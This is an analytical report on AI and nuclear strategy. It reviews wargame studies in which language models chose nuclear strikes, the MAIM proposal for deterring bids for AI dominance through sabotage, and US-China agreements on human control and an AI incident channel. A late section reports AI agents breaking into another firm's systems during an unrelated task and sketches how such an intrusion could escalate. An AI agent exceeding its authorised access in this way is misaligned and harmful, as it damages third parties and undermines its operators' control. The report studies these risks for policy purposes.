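The share of games that include a nuclear strike also sounds more alarming than the share of decisions that are nuclear strikes. According to the LessWrong essay, no model chose actions of 450 or higher more than 11 per cent of the time. The average game lasted about 16 turns, with two decisions a turn. If each decision had even a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, about 47 per cent of games would include one.

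### What a deadline changes

Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may become aggressive when time runs out. The strike threshold helps to explain why, because it falls when waiting is harmful even without an attack. Suppose a state assigns a loss of 25 to starting a war, 100 to being struck first and 30 to losing the dispute. Early in the game, with a 20 per cent chance of losing the dispute, the expected loss from waiting is 6 if no attack comes, and the threshold is 19/94, or about 0.20. On the last turn, when the state is certain to lose the dispute unless it strikes, that loss rises to 30, so it should strike even if it expects no attack.

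GPT-5.2's reasoning in one game followed this pattern. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that a nuclear strike might invite retaliation but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited strike and won. The game ended there under the rules, so its rival could not retaliate.

Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. The open-ended games concerned alliances and rising powers, while in some of those with deadlines, players learned that their regime or nation might not survive. Payne says that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in early rounds of a first-strike scenario when no deadline was enforced, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered. But he does not list that scenario among the nine open-ended games, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this evidence.

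The first-strike scenario was close to an instruction to attack. Players read that intelligence agencies had high confidence an attack was coming, and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". With p that high and F that low, striking is also the better choice under the strike-threshold model. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of one such game. In another, Claude noted that its general intelligence about the enemy was only moderately reliable. It began by pulling its forces back to their starting positions, and eventually won.

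### One model in three experiments

Two studies from August 2026 also tested GPT-5.2, and together with Payne's they show how much depends on the set-up.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. It comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. Each model recommended one action from a fixed list and answered every version of a question five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

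In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and a launch would win at once. In this report's terms, F was zero, so a player that cared only about winning would always launch. GPT-5.2 nearly always launched, even when its side was already certain to win.

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear strike |
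|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis, with five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against a nuclear-armed rival | At most 17% of appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Deadline of 12 to 20 turns, against a nuclear-armed rival | At most 100% of appearances |
| Touchent | Last move against a rival that can't retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

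These rates are not directly comparable, because each appearance in Payne's tournament contains many decisions. But calling GPT-5.2 cautious or warlike would make little sense without describing the situation it was in.

Small changes of wording mattered too. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's runs in English and none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the English prompt but told the model which language to reason in, which adds nothing to the strategic problem. Told to reason in English, it launched in 93 per cent of runs, compared with 40 per cent without the instruction. Told to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37 per cent. The switch to Japanese had no clear effect on the models that launched almost every time in English.

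Jensen and colleagues found that models' answers varied even when the wording of a question stayed the same. All five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A staff officer who asked only once could give a commander a recommendation that the model would not produce again.

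### Do the rules cause the escalation?

League and Dawson tested the objection that these games reward escalation. In their first game, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute set their own goals and described their moves without a list of options. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two states again avoided war. In the third version, they told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game led to nuclear use.

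This suggests that the goal mattered more than the weapons. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also set different goals from Payne's and let players choose their moves freely, so they can't say which difference explains the milder results. They propose a few hundred runs with one model, varying the goals and the freedom of moves separately. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and stalemates were common.

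The rules may also explain why no model in Payne's study chose any of the eight concessions among its 30 options. A player that escalated less than its rival lost territory, and several scenarios warned that backing down would bring disaster. Players also could not negotiate a deal in which each side gave something up. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small follow-up, the models often proposed combinations, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

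Payne can reply that the same rules produced very different games. In a scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities, and their game ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear signal. The rules penalized restraint but did not prevent it. Real governments also sometimes decide they must win a dispute, and Payne's results are most relevant to them and less relevant to two governments that fear each other and want to be left alone.

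### Strategy books and missing politics

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training text, which contains much more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. Touchent's results fit this explanation, because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, but he could not inspect the training data. League and Dawson saw a cruder form of the problem in Napoleonic wargames, where France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

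Human officers also read Schelling and Kahn, and a model's bias still matters if governments use it as an adviser. The objection is stronger against Payne's claim that his games support Schelling's and Kahn's theories, because a model that learned from their books and then reasons as they did is not independent evidence that they were right. The training text also doesn't make models hawkish about everything. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios about whether a state should build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99 per cent of the time.

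The games also leave out most domestic politics. The leaders in Payne's games had biographies and worried about their reputations, but no parliament could refuse them money and no general could resign. This omission could bias the results either way, because voters and allies can hold a leader back, but fear of looking weak at home can make a leader more willing to fight. Neither models nor human players face real consequences if their country is destroyed in a game, and League and Dawson note that wargames in general push players towards action.

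Finally, as Payne says, no government proposes to let a language model decide on nuclear war. The models would more likely advise people, who might reject a reckless recommendation or, through automation bias, accept it. None of these three studies had a person decide whether to follow the model's recommendation. They also lack a human baseline. Payne says Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than people, but they claimed only that the models' responses can be more aggressive.

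### Games and workshops with human players

Before language models could play wargames, the RAND Corporation ran one in which people commanded increasingly autonomous forces. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) report in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much freedom they gave their machines to signal resolve. This is risky because, in the earlier model of machines responding to machines, giving them more freedom would increase the number of exchanges before anyone can intervene.

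Wong and colleagues argue that deterrence used to depend on people understanding other people. They say people must now also judge what a rival's machines will do, and machines may have to interpret signals that people send. Their game could not show how often people or machines would misjudge each other, and they recommended playing more scenarios.

In a Washington workshop for the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (March 2026), participants considered an attack by a large number of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. Instead of playing through a war, they ranked possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They most preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics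 highly escalatory and politically unacceptable over NATO territory, even if presented as information warfare.

The study concludes that the nuclear threshold depends on an attack's target, physical damage and casualties, and that using AI does not by itself raise or lower it. This is plausible because a government can count casualties more easily than it can establish whether software guided the drones. The conclusion also supports the earlier argument for doctrines that define threats by their effects. But a ranking of responses to one AI-enabled attack can't show how people would have responded to the same attack without AI.

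The Atlantic Council study also finds that speed and opaque software leave more room for misjudgement, and that people may struggle to tell interference from an ordinary failure. Waiting for a certain level of damage before escalating offers little protection if the damage report is false.

### Speed, attack vectors and doctrine in the games

Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns rather than the time available to think. They tested what happens when an opportunity is about to disappear, not when someone has seven minutes to judge a missile warning. Neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues varied decision time either. RAND's game comes closest to testing the claim that faster machines cause escalation, but it provides one example rather than a measurement.

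The effect of adding more ways to attack has been tested even less. Payne's 30 options include sanctions, artillery and several kinds of nuclear threat, but no cyberattack and no attack on satellites. Jensen and colleagues offered only conventional force, nuclear force or neither. Players in these experiments could not break into a power grid that also served a bomber base, so the games don't test whether such entanglement would make a crisis skip steps in escalation.

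Jensen and colleagues asked models to advise different countries in otherwise identical scenarios. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. In the follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Models therefore seem to draw on what states have said and done, though the differences could also reflect stereotypes in their training text.

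Payne's tournament shows that predictable restraint can be dangerous. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and usually followed through. Its rivals came to expect this and escalated. A reputation for restraint lowers a rival's p, which makes a war of fear less likely, but it can also lower the F of a rival that wants territory, because that rival expects a weaker response. Doctrine has to convey both that a state will not attack first and that it will respond if attacked.

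Rivals in the tournament de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 per cent of 285 explicit conditional nuclear threats. This is a poor measure of deterrence because Payne counted a threat as a failure if it stopped a rival from escalating further but did not make the rival back down.

No experiment here compared pairs of players who had an accurate account of each other's doctrine with pairs who didn't. None varied how much of a victim's nuclear force would survive a first strike, although the strike threshold suggests this should matter most. A better test would repeat one crisis many times with the same players, changing only how much of the force would survive and how many minutes the players have to decide. If the model is right, cutting the time should lead to many more first strikes when little of the force would survive, but hardly any more when most of it would.

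## Whether threats of sabotage can deter a bid for AI dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the attempt, an idea it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. MAIM is a hard test of whether deterrence needs doctrine, because the paper predicts that it will arise largely by itself. AI projects are so easy to sabotage, and in so many ways, that rivals could threaten them before agreeing on any rules.

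### The argument

The argument starts from the danger of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might quickly develop weapons nobody could resist, and might even overcome nuclear deterrence. If the state lost control of the AI, its rivals would be in danger too, so they have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.

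The gap between the leader and everyone else is what matters. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say a large gap would most plausibly come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for a rival to close.

Rivals could detect a bid for AI dominance early and stop it. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, and security at most AI companies is poor. A rival could begin with espionage, then covertly spoil a training run, launch open cyberattacks, or finally bomb the data centres and their power supply. It might also cut off the supply of advanced chips. A state that knows this should expect its bid to fail, and so hold back. This is deterrence by denial, achieved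 by attacking the project rather than defending against it.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not allow a reliable disarming strike or a perfect missile defence. Obstacles such as decoys and the lack of any realistic test would remain, he says, and the defender could isolate its command networks. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might still attack if it wrongly thought its rival was about to become safe from nuclear retaliation.

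### Measures to make sabotage less dangerous

Hendrycks and colleagues think stability requires more than vulnerability. They want states to declare an escalation ladder so that a rival recognises a small act of sabotage as a warning rather than the start of a war. They would put large data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also want transparency and, eventually, AI-assisted inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from a data centre serving ordinary customers.

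States would also avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a precedent, because in it the superpowers chose to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles. But neither superpower wanted to have to launch those missiles, whereas under MAIM each state would leave exposed the AI projects that its rival might want to destroy.

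In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that a government that favours MAIM should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Rivals could then see more of its work and sabotage it without missiles. But weaker security would also help criminals steal a model, which conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' other aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

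The name MAIM invites comparison with mutual assured destruction, but the two work quite differently:

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that a rival considers a threat |
| What the response does | Punishes the attacker | Stops the project |
| What has to remain possible | Retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
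| Whether the attacker's identity matters | Yes, the victim must know whom to punish | No, the project stops whoever sabotaged it |
| Whether waiting is safe | Yes, if enough weapons would survive | Only while sabotage would still work |

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised the comparison between MAIM and mutual assured destruction soon after MAIM was proposed. They feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, which could result in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr later argued more sharply, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction, which rested on neither side being able to strike first successfully.

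Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the nuclear parallel as a teaching aid, and that MAIM requires neither retaliation nor proof of who carried out the sabotage. This answers critics who complain that MAIM lacks a secure second strike. But it doesn't address the problem in the last row of the table, which is that MAIM gives a frightened government much less reason to wait than secure nuclear forces do.

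A formal comparison in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches an even gloomier result. Let V be the value of winning, π the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the cost of disaster if it does not, and I the cost of acting. Striking first pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

If I is 5, D is 100 and π is 0.1, V has to exceed 950. If D doubles, V has to exceed 1,850, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The cost of disaster has no such effect in the paper's model of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across a wide range of tasks. A state that holds back does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, because its rival carries on. MAIM is an attempt to change that assumption, since a state that can stop its rival's project does not have to race to avoid losing.

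### Why a closing window favours early action

The strike threshold has to change slightly here, because a government can wait, learn more about a project and sabotage it later. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival's project led to dominance. Sabotage would bring a loss of 20 from retaliation and other harm, and would have an 80 per cent chance of working if carried out now. The state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the project is dangerous, and it will know for certain in six months.

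If it acts now, its expected loss is 20 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 100, or 26. If it waits, it loses nothing when the project turns out to be harmless, and can still try sabotage when it does not:

| Chance that sabotage works in six months | Expected loss from waiting | Threshold for acting now | Better choice at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 1.00 | Wait |
| 50% | 21 | 0.40 | Wait |
| 20% | 30 | 0.25 | Sabotage now |

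The evidence against the project is the same in every row, but in the last row the state attacks a project that it thinks is probably harmless, because waiting to find out is too risky.

The table helps explain why Hendrycks and colleagues worry about hardening. A state that starts moving its data centres underground gives its rival a reason to attack before the move is finished. Once it is finished, the danger of attack passes. If sabotage had only a 20 per cent chance of working both now and later, the rival would gain nothing on average by trying, even if it were sure the project was dangerous.

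Fear can also lead a rival to attack first. Jason Ross Arnold's AI Frontiers article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a "preemptive spiral", which applies Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack to rival AI projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. They also blame these dangers on the race itself. For example, they think Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. MAIM would at least give it options short of war.

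This defence is reasonable, since governments would probably consider sabotage even if nobody had named it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want international norms to be more accepting of sabotage against such projects. If wider acceptance cut a saboteur's losses from 20 to 10, the threshold in the last row would fall from 0.25 to about 0.14. Attacks might then become more common, though each might be less likely to start a war.

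Mazarr doubts that the window would close suddenly. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others, with years between a discovery and a usable weapon. If he is right, governments can wait, but they also have less need for MAIM. Delaney sees the same trade-off. Very fast progress could take China by surprise, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive lead. The case for MAIM is strongest when the pace is somewhere in between.

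### Recognising a bid for dominance

Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what AI models are being trained there. Arnold thinks the proposal relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres as signs of progress. Better algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that cost far less to develop than leading American ones. Work spread over a dozen or more laboratories is also hard to follow, and a spy who monitors a project can steal its secrets too.

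Either a false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to sabotage what it believes is a bid for superintelligence, but China is only building a national cloud-computing service. American spies might also miss a new kind of model until it was too late.

Even with good intelligence, a government would have to decide what counted as a bid for dominance. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a salami-slicing problem, because a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line. But suppose AI systems do 40 per cent of a company's research one year, 70 per cent the next and 95 per cent the year after, with people still approving the results. A rival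 could argue that the company had crossed the line, and the company could sincerely deny it.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a similar threat in the 2018 American nuclear posture review might instead protect an American AI project, because China might not dare to sabotage it by cyberattack if that meant risking nuclear war. Both arguments can be right, in which case ambiguity helps deter sabotage of the project as well as the project itself.

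### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state, which could rebuild its data centres, move the work elsewhere or spread it among many sites. Cutting off grid power may not shut a data centre down. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports two recent cases in which on-site backup kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

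A delay can still be valuable. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. A six-month delay would erase that lead, though it would matter little against a lead of five years. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM only to hold back the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can build a verification system. They add that a state that hardens its project has to spend money and time it could have used for research.

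Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison shows that a state can attack a rival's project without waiting for the rival to strike. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States could. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe the American efforts as ongoing, which suggests that they have not deterred Iran from pursuing the programme and are, at best, preventing it from succeeding.

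The risk of retaliation depends on how a rival attacks. Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that the victim could hardly mistake a large missile strike, but might never learn who had carried out a cyberattack or an assassination. A threat to retaliate is therefore least effective against covert sabotage, which is probably also what a cautious rival would try first. That caution could weaken in a wider conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, and Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once such a war had begun.

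Delaney, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance of the whole sequence.

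These figures are one analyst's judgements. Raising each by ten points would bring the total to 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would bring it to 15 per cent. The 25 per cent also includes cases in which China carries out serious attacks and the United States then gives way, which would be successful coercion after deterrence had failed. The chance that threats alone would be enough may therefore be below 25 per cent, unless the United States held back because it expected the attacks.

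### Policies and alternatives since the proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that for MAIM to work, the United States had to make clear its position on rivals' destabilising AI projects. The US government's stated ambitions for its own AI suggest that it wants to win a race. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, cites an executive order of November 2025 that compared the national AI effort with the Manhattan Project, and quotes President Trump as saying in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins." A government that wants to win has little reason to leave its own data centres open to sabotage, though it might still sabotage someone else's.

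Jacob Stokes, a former American national security official, considers that one-sided option in *Superpowers and AGI*. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the paper discusses what the United States could do if China were about to build AGI first. Stokes suggests sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and treats missile strikes as the last and most dangerous option. His proposal resembles the ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but it includes no American restraint in return, so China would gain nothing by holding back.

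RAND researchers have moved towards proposals to protect AI projects instead. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and disperse and harden its own systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of progress.

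By the window calculation, a fully hardened project is safer from attack than an exposed one, so the RAND approach would be more stable once it was in place. The transition would be difficult because a rival might see the hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance. Promises and openness would matter most during this period. Once projects are hardened, states also lose the ability to stop a truly dangerous one. That loss matters a great deal if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about superintelligence, but very little if Mazarr is.

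### Many ways to attack, and a line to stay behind

A final example distinguishes the effect of adding attack vectors from the role of a threshold. Suppose a state can run an ordinary AI programme worth 20 to it, or make a bid for dominance worth 60 if nobody stops it. Its rival has several independent ways to sabotage the bid, each with a 30 per cent chance of success. With two ways, the bid survives 49 per cent of the time and is worth 29 on average, so the state makes the bid. With six, the bid survives 12 per cent of the time and is worth 7 on average, so the state prefers its ordinary programme.

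More ways to attack therefore deter the bid, but only because the rival leaves the ordinary programme alone. If the rival demanded a complete halt, holding back would be worth nothing, and the state would do better to make the bid, which is worth 7. Rehman and colleagues made this objection, arguing that halting AI development would harm a state about as much as the sabotage would. If the rival attacked every large AI project because it couldn't tell them apart, the ordinary programme would be worth about 2, and the state would again do better to make the bid.

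Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection by limiting the threat to especially risky methods of AI development, such as a recursion, so that a state can keep developing AI in safer ways. They are right, but this makes the threshold for sabotage as important as the means. A rival does not have to negotiate the threshold in a treaty or define it exactly. Delaney points out that NATO has never specified what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a member shot it down, and that Russia would probably take more risks if it knew nobody would shoot.

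But both sides can track an aircraft on radar. A rival needs very good spies, or access granted by the state running the project, to know whether AI systems are designing their successors without human direction. Without either, the rival could still wreck a data centre, but the state that owned the centre would have little reason to believe that a more cautious project would have been spared.

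## What agreements can do for time and control

Rivals that can't inspect each other's AI projects can still agree on how to behave in a crisis. Such agreements can lower p, the believed chance of an imminent attack. They can also give leaders more time to check a warning, or make fighting easier to stop. Most of them don't protect missiles or submarines, so they barely change F, the loss a state expects in a war that it starts.

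The hotline between Washington and Moscow helped keep p low in June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, during Israel's war with its Arab neighbours, President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. He used the hotline to explain why, so that Soviet leaders would not think the United States was joining the war.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 gave Soviet leaders more time by eliminating the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach parts of the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes. In Blair's timeline, detection, assessment, transmission and launch take 20 minutes. If the Soviet Union needed as long, its missiles could not have left their silos before the Pershings landed. The telephone line between the Indian and Pakistani directors of military operations helps the two countries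 stop fighting, as it did in May 2025.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Lima statement is narrower than the American promise because it leaves out the work that informs a decision, such as interpreting a warning, at least some of which the American promise covers.

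It is unclear how far the 2022 promise still guides American policy. In December 2024, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The Trump administration did not publish a posture review in 2025, which might have renewed or replaced Biden's promise. Late that year, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into NC3. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against.

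In the SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find broad agreement that people should control nuclear decisions, but none on which actions this covers. One government may mean that a person has to approve each step, while another may mean that a person watches the system and can intervene. Governments also define nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differently. In China, according to Su and colleagues, the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems. The American definition also includes the infrastructure for following events, planning, and directing forces. Both governments could therefore promise to keep people in control of NC3 but have different systems in mind.

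A president could fully keep the Lima promise and still depend on AI to interpret warnings, select intelligence reports and draw up his options. The promise would be useful because it would rule out a machine launching without human approval, but it would not make an alarm more likely to be true.

It also leaves out conventional weapons and cyber operations that could threaten a rival's NC3. Su and colleagues point out that AI could give such tools even to states without nuclear weapons. They suggest that nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems they find destabilising and begin with modest goals. For example, two states might promise not to treat a warning as confirmed until two sensors agree, with separate software interpreting each. This would improve the evidence behind the decision as well as keeping a person in charge of it.

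Presidents Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the next day that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would extend human control to conventional war. But Bessent also said people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, which is a much stricter rule. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the stricter rule but probably not the first. He also described the limit as a ban on launching a major operation without a person. On that reading, machines could still exchange fire at full speed once a person had started the operation.

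Xi himself spoke in more general terms. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports him as saying that the two countries should make sure AI always stays under human control. The White House had not yet published an account of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Meanwhile, the US armed forces are preparing to use more autonomous weapons. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

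### An intrusion that no government ordered

Human control of weapons would not prevent a crisis that begins with a company's software. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another firm's systems, and OpenAI realised this only days later. Both firms were American, so nobody had to wonder whether a foreign government was attacking. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

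Suppose an American company's agents break into a Chinese electricity company while trying to complete some unrelated task. The table gives one way the next ten days might go:

| Day | What China knows | What the United States knows | What Washington could credibly say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An intruder is working very fast from rented American servers | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 | The intruder is in other firms too | Its own agencies deny involvement, but many companies could be responsible | Very little, since a guilty government would also deny it |
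| 7 | Nobody has explained the intrusion | The company has recognised its agents and stopped them | Whose agents they were and when they stopped |
| 10 | Whether the American account fits the evidence in its own networks | How the agents got in and what they left behind | How to close the routes they used |

The company's records would prove less than they seem to, because a government that had ordered the operation would also have accurate records and could invent an innocent task for the agents. Helping China to close the routes is better evidence, because a real attacker would lose its access by doing so. But that help might also reveal how the company's best models work. After the September summit, Trump said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

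Suppose Beijing puts the chance that Washington ordered the intrusion at 30 per cent. If an innocent government would always deny it and a guilty one would deny it 95 per cent of the time, a denial lowers that chance only to 29 per cent. Suppose instead that Washington reports the intrusion before Beijing complains, and helps remove the agents. If innocent governments would do this half the time and guilty ones 5 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 4 per cent.

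By the same figures, the chance would rise to 45 per cent if Washington reported nothing. Silence looks more suspicious once both sides expect warnings, but an innocent government might be silent only because the company had noticed nothing or was still consulting its lawyers. A law that made companies report such incidents to their own government within hours could do as much good as the line between the two capitals.

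The reverse case might be harder to calm. American officials have already dealt with many AI-run intrusions by groups linked to China, so they would have more reason to suspect Beijing. They might also doubt that a Chinese company could act without its government's knowledge.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

Before 2026, the US and Chinese governments had last held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has also published a warning that rivals could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation (Tsinghua CISS). Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. Their Washington summit in September ended without a formal AI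 agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but both governments then announced plans for an incident channel.

The Chinese and American announcements are nearly identical. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists the same two items but calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. China kept "AI" in its own text but said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The Chinese ministry also announced that the two countries' armed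 forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

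At Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to CNA. They also joined President Vladimir Putin in declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the declaration set no deadline or format for the talks, and Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) points out that it does not mention AI.

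The September announcement gave no start date for the channel and left unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. If any attack by AI agents counted, the attacks CrowdStrike recorded in October 2026 would have led to at least four reports a day, and officials might miss an important one.

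Espionage makes the definition even harder. Neither government will report its own spies, so the channel can cover only intrusions that a government is willing to disown. A government whose spies had been caught might falsely claim that a company's AI agents had run out of control, and after a few such claims the other government would not believe a true one.

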